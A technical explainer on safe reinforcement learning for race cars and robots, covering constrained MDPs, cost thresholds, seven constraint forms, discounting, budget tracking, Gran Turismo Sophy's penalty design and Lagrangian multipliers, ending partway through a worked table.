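# Safe reinforcement learning on the race track and how limits become cost thresholds

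## How a track limit becomes a cost and a threshold

Safe reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error in settings where some errors are unacceptable. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, either during learning or once the controller is in use. Racing is a standard example. The car has to go as fast as it can without crossing the edge of the track, and in many corners the fastest line runs right along that limit.

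In reinforcement learning, a controller (or "agent") observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. A car's controller might observe position, heading and speed, choose a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting, and receive the metres gained along the track as its reward. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It can involve randomness, so the same policy may brake at slightly different points on two laps. An episode is one run from start to finish, after which the car returns to the start. The controller learns by trying actions and making those that brought more reward more likely, without being told which actions are right.

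*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that most of reinforcement learning's successes up to 2019 came from simulators, where trial and error is harmless. On a real track, trial and error is a problem because a learner can find the latest possible braking point for a corner only by getting close to it, and will sometimes brake too late before it has learned where that point is. The first attempts are the worst because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about while people work nearby.

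### The constrained problem

A designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every step off the track, but Ray and colleagues object that the designer cannot work out before training which penalty produces which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept it and leave the track anyway. If it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful, for example by staying parked so that it never leaves the track. OpenAI describes the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip. The designer sets an acceptable rate of collisions, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty for a collision until the car meets that rate.

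The usual mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which papers in the field trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, an episode length H, a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a threshold d. The cost is a number charged at each step for unsafe behaviour, and it stays separate from the reward. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

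maximise R(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ d.

E is the average over everything random: the start, the policy's own choices, gusts of wind and patches of dust. A policy is feasible if C(π) is at or below d, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest R(π). In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this formulation as one of the most popular of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Other papers write the threshold as τ or ξ, or call it a budget or a limit.

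In this formulation, a violation means C(π) > d, which is a property of the policy rather than of a single lap. A feasible policy can therefore have an occasional terrible lap if enough clean laps offset it.

### One lap with numbers

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 control steps at 20 steps a second, which is 50 seconds of driving, or roughly one lap. Each step the car spends outside the white lines (an excursion) has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The reward is the distance covered. A slow, careful driver might have an expected cost of 2 and cover 1,000 metres, while a fast driver trained without a constraint might have an expected cost of 60 and cover 1,500. A threshold of 25 allows the car to be off the track for 2.5 per cent of the time on average, or 1.25 seconds per lap. Ray and colleagues also used d = 25 with episodes of 1,000 steps for their simulated robots.

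Of the two drivers, only the slow one is feasible. It serves as the baseline policy, a policy known before learning starts that meets the constraint but performs poorly. Its expected cost is c0 = 2, and the gap d − c0 = 23 is the baseline margin.

Many better policies fit between the slow driver's expected cost of 2 and the threshold of 25. A crude one, which requires no learning, picks the fast driver with probability p before each lap and the slow driver otherwise. Its expected cost is 2 + 58p, which reaches 25 at p = 23/58, or about 0.40, and the expected distance then rises to about 1,200 metres. A cleverer policy would do better still by using its 25 excursions in the corners where running wide gains the most.

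The lottery also shows why the best policy usually has an expected cost of exactly 25. Take any policy that has an expected cost below 25 and is slower than the fast driver. Giving the fast driver a small enough share of the laps shortens the average lap time and keeps the expected cost at or below 25, so the original policy cannot have been the best. The only exception is when the fastest driver already meets the limit, and then the constraint has no effect. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that when the constraint binds, the optimal policy is deterministic except in one state, where it randomises between two actions with the odds chosen so that expected cost equals the threshold. On the track, that could mean a car that brakes late for one corner on some laps and early on others. The definition of a policy therefore has to allow randomness.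 As *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes, a deterministic optimal policy may not exist in a CMDP.

In practice, learners stay slightly below the threshold because they have to estimate their own cost, and a careful learner leaves room for error. For their proofs in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) also assume that the optimal policy's expected cost is strictly below d, although it may be arbitrarily close.

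On four laps in ten, the lottery picks a driver who spends an average of 60 steps off the track, yet it still satisfies the constraint. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the white line. The CMDP leaves that judgment to whoever chooses the cost and the threshold.

### What to count, how to add it up, how much to allow

The phrase "stay on the track" hides three decisions that people often run together.

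Enforcing a track limit requires a definition of when a car is off the track. Under the *2026 F1 driving standards guidelines*, a driver has left the track if no part of the car remains in contact with it, and the white lines are part of the track but the kerbs are not. Suppose a car two metres wide runs parallel to the line. Under the Formula 1 rule, it is off once its centre is about a metre beyond the line. A rule based on the centre of mass would trigger at the line itself, and a rule against any wheel crossing would trigger when the centre is still about a metre inside the line. According to GPFans' *F1 no-nonsense track limits ruling for Bahrain Grand Prix*, the definition used in racing once changed between sessions and even between corners, and the far edge of the kerb sometimes replaced the white line.

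Researchers have used costs that differ much more than this. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assign a cost of 1 when a simulated car collides or leaves the road, and in a simpler task they assign a cost of 1 whenever a race car exceeds 1.5 metres per second. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) constrains the distance between the car and the centre of the track, so a car incurs a cost for using the outer half of the road, even though driving there is legal. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) has a similar cost for driving near the edge and a second cost for braking, which limits slowness and has little to do with safety. A designer could also assign a cost to skids, on the theory that a car tends to skid before it leaves the track. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that a badly chosen cost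 function produces an unsafe agent, just as a badly chosen reward does. They reply, in part, that a good cost function carries over from one task to the next. That seems right for a track, where the rule for leaving it is the same whether the car is chasing a lap time or saving fuel.

Summing the cost over a lap treats 25 brief, scattered excursions the same as 25 in a row, which at racing speed would take the car across the gravel. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise the summed cost for this reason and propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which is 1 for the first lap and 25 for the second. Many algorithms also discount, multiplying the cost at step t by γ to the power t for some γ slightly below 1. This can change whether a driver meets the threshold. If the fast driver's 60 excursions fall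 evenly over the lap and γ is 0.99, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the discounted total is about 6, which is well below a threshold of 25, while the plain sum of 60 is above it.

The last decision is how much cost to allow, and Ray and colleagues say that a human makes it. They justify having a threshold by arguing that safety requirements saturate, meaning that past some point, reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Some racing rules fit this argument. RacingNews365 reported that for one Qatar Grand Prix, drivers had three chances over the whole race before a track-limits case went to the stewards, whereas in practice and qualifying a single breach lost them the lap time. The race rule is an allowance, though it counts occasions rather than steps. Zhang and colleagues reject loose allowances for driving on the road, because one inadmissible action there can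 be catastrophic, and they aim for zero cost at every step. Both positions are reasonable for the hazards they address, since an allowance of 25 steps makes sense beside a wide painted run-off area, but no allowance makes sense beside a concrete wall.

The decisions also depend on one another, which is easy to miss when a paper reports only the threshold. If the slow baseline puts one wheel over the line for 30 steps of each lap, those steps add no cost under the Formula 1 definition, and the expected cost stays at 2. If any wheel over the line counts instead and d stays at 25, the supposedly safe baseline violates the constraint before learning begins.

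### Where a baseline comes from and what it is good for

A safe policy is relatively easy to find in racing because the car can nearly always go slowly. The sideways force a car needs in a corner grows with the square of its speed, so at half the speed the tyres have to supply a quarter of the grip. A baseline policy can come from a cautious human driver, a hand-tuned controller that follows the centre line at a modest pace, or training in a simulator. Wendl and colleagues use simulators and recorded driving data in this way, and they require the policy to meet the constraint under every version of the car's dynamics consistent with the simulator's known error.

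A baseline first of all gives a learner proof that the constraint can be met. Without one, the learner might be searching for a policy that does not exist. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls a policy "strictly safe" if its expected cost is below the threshold by some margin. A learner can use that margin to try unknown policies. In the running example, the worst possible lap has a cost of 1,000, one for every step. An unknown policy could therefore drive one randomly chosen lap in 44, with the slow driver taking the rest, and the expected cost would still not exceed 25. Learning this way is slow, but it requires no knowledge of the unknown policy. It does require c0, which in practice someone has to estimate from a finite number of laps.

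The baseline also supplies safe initial data. Its laps show how the car responds to steering and where the corners are, but they contain little about how the tyres behave near the limit of their grip, where the remaining speed can be gained. The learner can also fall back on the baseline when a manoeuvre starts to look dangerous. A policy that is safe at 60 kilometres an hour may be no help if it takes over at 150 in the middle of a bend, so the handover has to come early enough for the slow policy to control the car.

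### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Constraining the final policy is different from constraining every policy used during training. Suppose a car learns over 1,000 laps, and its policies have an expected cost of 60 per lap for the first 500 laps and 10 after that. The final policy is well within the threshold of 25, but the car was off the track for about 30,000 steps during the first 500 laps. That wouldn't matter in a simulator, but a real car might have been wrecked before lap 501.

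Ray and colleagues therefore report the cost of the final policy separately from the cost rate, which is the total cost of all training divided by the number of steps. With d = 25 and 1,000 steps per episode, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that training episodes met the constraint on average. The learner just described has a rate of 0.035 and fails. However, a learner can pass this test and still violate the constraint in half of its training episodes. For example, 500 laps at a cost of 45 and 500 at a cost of 5 give a rate of exactly 0.025.

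Wendl and colleagues set the stricter standard that every policy the car drives during learning must satisfy C(π) ≤ d. The car may drive slow laps while it learns, but it may not violate this constraint. Liu and colleagues require the constraint to hold with high probability over all episodes together. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) says that methods built on large neural networks typically cannot guarantee that they never run a policy that violates the constraint during training. Ray and colleagues give part of the reason, which is that standard methods that learn without a model of the car or a memory of past driving must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

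## One track limit written as different constraints

Two drivers can have the same expected cost but very different laps. Suppose Driver A is off the track for 20 steps in every lap of 1,000 steps. Driver B is off for all 1,000 steps in 2 per cent of laps and never leaves the track in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 20, so both are feasible with d = 25. The probability of leaving the track during a lap is 100 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B.

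*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the expected cost from a finite number of test runs, which works well for A and badly for B. In 20 test laps, B has a 67 per cent chance of having no bad laps, which gives an estimated cost of 0. One bad lap among the 20 gives an estimate of 50. The true value is 20, and no set of 20 laps gives an estimate close to it.

### Seven ways to write the rule

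The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven forms of constraint, some of which distinguish between the two drivers. In the table, c_t is the cost at step t (1 off the track, 0 on it), and U is the set of states in which the car is off the track. P is probability, δ is the largest acceptable probability, and d_t is a threshold that applies only to step t. The numerical thresholds are examples.

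| Form | Constraint | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d, with d = 25 | passes (20) | passes (20) |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[number of steps with s_t in U] ≤ d, with d = 25 | passes (20) | passes (20) |
| Joint chance constraint | P(s_t in U for at least one t) ≤ δ, with δ = 5% | fails (100%) | passes (2%) |
| Expected cost per step | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t, with d_t = 0.025 | depends on where A runs wide | passes (0.02) |
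| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(c₁ + … + c_H ≤ d) = 1, with d = 25 | passes | fails |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed threshold | P(c_t ≤ d) = 1 for every t, with d = 0 | fails | fails |
| Almost-sure cost per step, changing threshold | P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t, with d_t = 1 beside run-off areas and 0 elsewhere | passes if A runs wide only beside run-off | fails |

The first two forms are equivalent here because the cost is 1 exactly when the car is in an unsafe state. They differ when the cost varies with the size of the violation, so that being two metres beyond the line has a higher cost than being ten centimetres beyond it, or when the cost depends on the action, such as hard braking.

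The joint chance constraint counts violations by lap instead of by step. A lap with one step over the line counts the same as a lap spent entirely in the gravel, much as it would under the track-limits rule for qualifying.

A limit on the expected cost per step applies to each step of the lap separately. Driver B is off the track at each step with probability 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.025, so B passes. If A's 20 excursions fall at random over the lap, A also has an expected cost of 0.02 at every step and passes. If A cuts the same corner on every lap, the expected cost at those steps is 1 and A fails, although the lap total is the same in both cases.

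The last three forms hold "almost surely", which means with probability 1. An almost-sure limit on the total applies to each lap separately, so A can run wide for 20 steps on every lap, while B's rare bad laps break the limit. With a cost of 0 or 1, a fixed limit per step either forbids the car from ever leaving the track (d = 0) or lets it do anything (d = 1). Model predictive control usually uses the strict form, with the track edge as a boundary for every planned position. A changing threshold is more flexible, and Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that varies along a road. On a circuit, it could allow excursions beside painted run-off and forbid them beside a wall.

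These forms cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. With the thresholds in the table, the joint chance constraint rules out A and admits B, while the almost-sure limit on the total admits A and rules out B. B is the better driver beside a concrete wall, because A would hit it on every lap. If there is a wide run-off area instead, A's brief excursions may be harmless, and B's laps outside the track are the greater concern.

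Another option, outside the seven, is to limit the probability that the total exceeds d. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies this form. With d = 25, the probability is 0 for A and 2 per cent for B. The paper warns that small errors in the learner's model can change which policies are feasible, because they move probability across the threshold. For example, suppose the model predicts that a driver's every lap will cost exactly 25, but the track has slightly less grip than predicted and every lap costs 26. The expected cost is 1 higher than predicted, but the probability of exceeding the threshold is 100 per cent instead of 0.

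A joint chance constraint can also encourage B's style of driving. Once the car has left the track, the lap already counts as unsafe, so further excursions on that lap make no difference to the constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports controllers that break the constraint on purpose for this reason. The paper uses "cost" for the performance measure that the controller minimises, so lower is better. In its simplest test environment, over 1,000 simulated runs, a standard chance-constrained controller had an average cost of 0.96 on unsafe runs and 16.38 on safe ones. The paper's alternative controller, which optimises performance only over the runs that stay safe, averaged 6.85 on unsafe runs and 16.23 on safe ones. Because it gained less from breaking the constraint, its average over all runs was higher, at 12.53 compared with 9.84. These averages imply that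 around 40 per cent of runs were unsafe under both controllers. A realistic limit for a race car would be much lower, and the effect could be smaller there.

### What discounting does to the count

Several of these forms often include the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, an excursion at step 500 counts about 0.0066 times as much as one at the start. The weights of all 1,000 steps add up to about 100 instead of 1,000. If excursions fall evenly over the lap, an undiscounted threshold of 25 corresponds to a discounted threshold of about 2.5.

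Excursions on a track usually cluster in corners. If Driver A's 20 steps come at the very start of the lap, their discounted total is about 18. If they come in the final corner, it is about 0.001, so they barely count toward the constraint even though the driver breaks the same rule for the same length of time.

If d stays at 25 after the discount is introduced, a driver who stays on the track for the first 138 steps, about seven seconds, can spend the remaining 862 steps off it and still have a discounted total just under 25. With a threshold of 2.5, the driver must stay on the track for the first 368 steps but can still spend the other 632 off it.

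Discounting makes long-run totals easier to learn. It suits a danger that matters less the later it comes, or a task that may stop at any moment, but hitting a wall is as bad at the last corner as at the first.

### From a count to a probability

Most learning algorithms handle expected totals more easily than probabilities of whole runs, so researchers look for a total that guarantees the probability they want. The usual tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. For the lap, this gives

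P(off at some step) ≤ P(off at step 1) + … + P(off at step H) = E[number of steps off].

The equality holds because c_t is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it equals 1. A policy with an expected count of at most d therefore leaves the track during a lap with probability at most d. For d = 25, this bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 5 per cent requires a threshold of 0.05, or an average of one step off the track every 20 laps.

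The bound is looser the longer the car stays off the track. The expected count equals the chance of any excursion multiplied by the average number of steps off in the laps that have one. That average is 20 for A and 1,000 for B. Driver B easily meets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of leaving the track, yet B's expected count of 20 is 400 times the threshold of 0.05. If a simulator ends the episode at the first excursion, the count cannot exceed 1, and the two sides of the bound are equal.

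In the other direction, a policy with at most a 5 per cent chance of leaving the track has an expected count of at most 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. So a threshold of 50 is looser than the 5 per cent limit, and a threshold of 0.05 is tighter. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the cumulative constraint as more lenient, which is correct for the threshold of 50. It also proves that learning with the probability constraint gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. That makes sense on the track, where the tight threshold rules out many drivers who rarely leave it but take a while to get back.

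The tight threshold can also rule out the baseline. At d = 0.05, the slow driver, who was meant to provide a safe start, violates the constraint because the baseline margin falls from 23 to −1.95.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives a sufficient condition for the tightened problem to have a solution. Its theorem for fixed-length episodes assumes that there is a policy whose chance of leaving the safe set is at most δ/H. With δ = 5 per cent and H = 1,000 steps, this means a driver who leaves the track in no more than one lap in 20,000. The assumption is stronger than necessary, since a driver who is off the track for a single step in one lap in 20 also has an expected count of 0.05 steps off the track per lap.

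For tasks that have no end, Paternain and colleagues use a discounted total, and their guarantee covers only the steps up to a chosen step T. Each of those steps has a weight of at least γ^T, so keeping the discounted count of unsafe steps at or below δγ^T keeps the chance of leaving the safe set before T at or below δ. At γ = 0.99, δ = 5 per cent and T = 500, the threshold is about 0.0003. With these values, the theorem assumes that there is a policy with a chance of about 1 in 300,000 of ever leaving the safe set.

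### A humanoid, a drone and a bound above one

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this bridge to real robots. They want the probability of an unsafe episode to be at most δ. Their framework can use that probability directly as the constraint, but they found that doing so tends to stall learning, possibly because a single yes or no for a whole episode gives the learner little to work with. They therefore charge a cost at every step:

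- 1 − δ/H if the robot is in an unsafe state,
- −δ/H if it is in a safe state,

and require the expected total to be at most 0. The small credit for safe steps is bookkeeping. Over H steps the deductions add up to δ, so the constraint is the same as an expected count of unsafe steps of at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of any unsafe step is then at most δ. In practice they also shrink the credit as the robot nears the edge of the safe set, which encourages it to keep its distance and can only make the constraint stricter.

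With discounting, the guarantee weakens. The constraint now limits the discounted count to (δ/H)(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)). The last step has the smallest weight, γ^(H−1), so the plain count is at most the discounted count divided by that weight. Together these give

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ^−(H−1)) / H.

The derivation is correct. When γ = 1, κ is 1 and the guarantee is exact. Mestres and colleagues show that for a fixed episode length, the error shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. Their experiments use γ = 0.99, which is too far from 1 for episodes this long, because the bound on the probability exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The humanoid's episodes last 10 seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps. With δ = 0.1, κ is about 30 and the bound is about 3. The drone makes 100 decisions a second, so its episodes have 1,000 steps. With δ = 0.05,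 κ is about 2,300 and the bound is about 115.

A sharper proof would not fix this. A humanoid that was safe for the first 498 steps of every episode and unsafe for the last two would satisfy the discounted constraint at these settings, although its chance of an unsafe episode would be 100 per cent. Mestres and colleagues propose dividing δ/H by κ as a remedy, which they acknowledge makes the constraint more conservative. This would shrink the drone's allowance by a factor of about 2,300. Raising γ to 0.9999 would reduce κ to about 1.03 for the humanoid, but Mestres and colleagues found that discounting improved performance in practice.

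The training code probably enforces something closer to the undiscounted constraint. It estimates cost by averaging over stretches of 24 or 32 steps, which can begin partway through an episode, so a fall late in an episode counts about as much as an early one. This may help explain why the robots behaved much better than the bound would suggest.

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. The safe set for walking included only states where the base was at least 0.67 metres high, the body's tilt was within set limits, and the centre of pressure was within the area spanned by the feet. With the same reward function, the method led to far fewer unsafe episodes than ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm with no safety constraint, and eventually earned a similar reward. On squatting, it was also safer than two established constrained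 methods. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well once the penalty was the right size, but that size varied a lot between tasks.

The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to reach changing targets while keeping 0.1 metres away from obstacles and the edge of its arena. Some obstacles flew towards it. The policies for both robots went from simulation to hardware without further training, and the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These demonstrations do not measure a failure rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an unsafe flight is below 5 per cent would take 59 flights in a row without a failure. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's conditions, including the number of runs per update and the size of each update.

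### Spending a budget step by step

An almost-sure limit on the whole lap can become a limit on each step if the car keeps track of how much of its allowance is left. Let b_t be the remaining budget before step t. It starts at b₁ = d, and each step subtracts the cost:

b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t.

The total stays at or below d exactly when c_t ≤ b_t at every step. Costs are never negative, so a budget that falls below zero cannot recover, and a budget that is still at zero or above after the last step was never overdrawn. A short run with d = 3 looks like this:

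| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget before the step | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of the step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Within budget? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The total is 4, and the per-step rule fails at step 6, when the total passes 3. This rule uses the changing threshold from the last row of the earlier table, with d_t = b_t. The threshold depends on what the car has already done, so its values aren't known before the lap starts.

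With discounting, the recurrence becomes b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t)/γ. At γ = 0.99, the budget remaining after each step's cost grows by about 1 per cent. Once the budget reaches 100, this growth covers the full cost of an excursion at every step, so the car can stay off the track indefinitely. A budget of 25 grows to 100 in 138 steps without an excursion, which gives the seven seconds in the discounting example.

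In their survey, Wachi and colleagues use this variable to show that the seven forms reduce to two general ones. The almost-sure limit with a changing threshold covers the other two almost-sure forms. The limit on expected cost per step covers the first two forms in the table and, through the union bound, gives a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint.

A policy that has to stay within a budget also needs to observe how much of it is left. Two cars can enter the last corner at the same position and speed, one with 20 steps of budget left and the other with none, and they should take the corner differently. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state for this reason, and its experiments show that in some environments the learner cannot find the best policy without this information. Starting each training episode with a random budget also produces one policy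 that works for many thresholds, so a team could change d without retraining. The method does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) changes the starting budget as training proceeds, using either a standard feedback controller or a second learner to set it, and claims that this can reduce those violations.

### What the stricter forms cost

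Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually make a system safer but lower its reward. On the track, these constraints rule out the lottery between the slow and fast drivers, because clean laps cannot offset a lap whose cost exceeds 25.

Feasibility is harder to establish too. An almost-sure limit depends on the worst lap that can happen, however unlikely. If a gust of wind can spin the slow driver off for 100 steps once in a million laps, that driver fails at d = 25, even with an expected cost of 2. No finite number of test laps can rule out such an event. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work on learning the smallest budget that a policy can respect with certainty. The guarantees in that earlier work assume that every possible event has at least some positive minimum probability, so they don't cover the one-in-a-million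 gust unless the minimum is even lower. The paper also cites proofs that problems with constraints that must hold with certainty at every step can be computationally hard to solve.

A car must still plan ahead when the limit applies at each step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a state in which the threshold is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5. A car that reaches a hairpin much too fast with no budget left is in the same position. Its last chance to comply was at the braking point, when it still met the per-step constraint.

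The method estimates the cost of each action, adds a margin for uncertainty, and allows only actions whose total fits within the current threshold. If no action qualifies, it penalises the action that led to that situation and triggers an emergency stop that returns the system to its starting state. A simulator can do this at any moment, but a racing version for a real car travelling at 150 kilometres an hour would have to start braking while the car still had room to stop.

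On two simulated robot tasks with a threshold of 20, the method with the emergency stop met the constraint in every episode, including during training. Three standard algorithms, one of which ignores safety, violated it during and after training. The method from *Saute RL* was much safer than those three but still exceeded the threshold in some episodes. The emergency-stop method finished with a lower reward than the others. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to the stops, which often came early because the uncertainty margin was wide, and which kept the learner from exploring.

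## Penalties and learned multipliers in racing agents

A constraint defines which drivers are acceptable, but a learning algorithm also needs a training signal that favors them. Racing researchers have provided this signal in two ways. They either deduct a fixed amount from the reward whenever the car leaves the track, or set a cost threshold and let the training procedure adjust the deduction until the cost meets it.

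### Fixed penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy

A prominent example of the first method is Gran Turismo Sophy, a controller that Sony AI trained to race against people in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Ten times a second, Sophy receives the car's motion, the load on each tyre, the positions of nearby cars and a map of roughly the next six seconds of track, then chooses a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. Its main reward is the distance it has gained along the centre line since the last step.

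The game engine counts the car as off course when three or more tyres are out of bounds. This tyre limit is stricter than the Formula 1 rule, but the boundary is looser because the game often treats kerbs and other tarmac outside the line as in bounds.

The reward includes six penalties:

| Penalty | When it applies | Size before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Off course | Three or more tyres are out of bounds | Time off course × speed squared |
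| Wall | The car touches a wall | Time in contact × speed squared |
| Tyre slip | The tyres slide in a different direction from where they point | Grows with the amount and angle of slip |
| Any collision | The car touches another car, whoever is at fault | 1 |
| Rear-end | The car hits one in front of it | Square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | The car rear-ends or sideswipes another on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | 1 |

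The penalty uses squared speed to discourage corner cutting, which can gain a lot of ground. With time in seconds, the penalty before weighting for a car that is off course for one full step is 1,000 at 100 kilometres an hour and 4,000 at 200. Sophy also receives no reward for progress while off course.

Wurman and colleagues combined the terms in a weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks. The Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, also needed different terms. The off-course penalty there is proportional to speed rather than to its square, because squaring Sarthe's high speeds would have produced enormous penalties, and it doubles in the first and final chicanes. The tyre-slip penalty does not apply at Sarthe, and the unsporting-collision penalty applies only there.

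The team first tried to assign blame for each collision and penalise Sophy accordingly, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team therefore penalised every collision, regardless of fault. At Sarthe, raising that penalty made Sophy very timid, so the team added the separate term for unsporting collisions.

To measure the effect of the off-course penalty, the team trained Sophy with and without it on the Lago Maggiore track, using five training runs for each version. With the penalty, 98 per cent of laps stayed within the course boundaries and the average lap time was 114.47 seconds. Without it, 90 per cent stayed within the boundaries and the average lap was slower, at 115.07 seconds. Most laps stayed within the boundaries even without the penalty, probably because the car still lost its progress reward when it left the course.

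In July 2021, Sophy beat three top players in time trials, by about 1.5 seconds on Dragon Trail Seaside, 0.2 seconds on Lago Maggiore and 1.8 seconds on Sarthe. A team of four human drivers won the first set of races against four copies of Sophy by 86 points to 70. After the developers changed the training, enlarged the neural network and adjusted the rewards slightly, Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52.

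In that rematch, Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received smaller penalties for going outside the course boundaries, particularly in the final chicane, where the developers had already doubled the off-course penalty.

The developers controlled Sophy's behaviour through policy selection as well as through the weights. They saved thousands of policies during training and kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, excursions and collisions. They then ran these policies through driving tests and tournaments, and a committee chose the finalists with the help of test drivers. This selection partly served as a threshold, since people looked at how often each policy left the track before deciding which one to race.

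Later research leaves more of that decision to training. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Sophy as evidence that reinforcement learning can outperform champion drivers. They argue that safety rewards alone often fail to ensure that a policy strictly meets its constraints, and they use thresholds with learned multipliers instead.

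### Why a fixed weight does not set a count

Sophy's rate of 98 per cent clean laps resulted from the developers' weights, the track, the car and the learning algorithm together. The developers did not choose it as a target, and they had to train the policy to find out what it was.

The slow and fast drivers from the first section (2 steps off the track and 1,000 metres, against 60 steps and 1,500 metres) show the difficulty. With a fixed deduction of w metres for each step off the track, the learner maximises

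R(π) − w C(π),

so the slow driver scores 1,000 − 2w and the fast driver scores 1,500 − 60w. At w = 8, the fast driver wins by 1,020 to 984. At w = 9, the slow driver wins by 982 to 960. A small change in the weight has moved the expected cost from 60 to 2, and the designer who wanted 25 has got neither.

The two drivers score the same at w = 500/58, or about 8.62. At that weight, every lottery between them also has the same score, so maximizing the score does not favor the one the designer wants, which has an expected cost of 25.

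A real learner can choose from many intermediate policies, so the cost usually changes more gradually. Suppose that on one track, the best policy for a weight of w has an expected cost of 60 − 5w, down to a minimum of 0. A weight of 7 then gives an expected cost of 25. Suppose that on a second track, each excursion gains twice as much distance. A deduction of 7 metres has only half the effect there, so the expected cost is 42.5. The designer would need a weight of 14 to get back to 25.

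This is consistent with what happened at Sarthe, where corners were particularly easy to cut and the developers had to change the penalty. A new car, different tyres or a different progress reward could also change the right penalty weight, and the designer would have to search for it again.

A fixed weight makes sense when the designer knows how much to deduct for an excursion. If every step on the grass set the car back 7 metres, deducting 7 metres would be correct, and no threshold would be needed. Usually the designer knows how many excursions are acceptable but has no independent way to choose the deduction.

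### Learning the weight from a threshold

The second method starts with the acceptable number and searches for the price. It combines the reward and the constraint in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the multiplier. The learner searches for the policy that maximizes L, while the training procedure adjusts λ to minimize L. It does this by raising λ when the cost is above d and lowering λ when the cost is below d.

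For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the learner is maximising R(π) − λC(π). That is the fixed-penalty problem again, with λ as the weight. The difference is that λ changes after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)).

The step size η determines how far λ moves, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the car for leaving the track.

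Take the first track, where the best policy for a given λ has an expected cost of 60 − 5λ. Let d = 25 and η = 0.1, start with no penalty, and assume that the learner finds the best policy before each update. The first three updates are:

| Update | λ before | Expected cost | Cost minus d | Change in λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 35 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 42.5 | 17.5 | +1.75 | 5.25 |
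| 3 | 5.25 | 33.75 | 8.75 | +0.875 | 6.125 |

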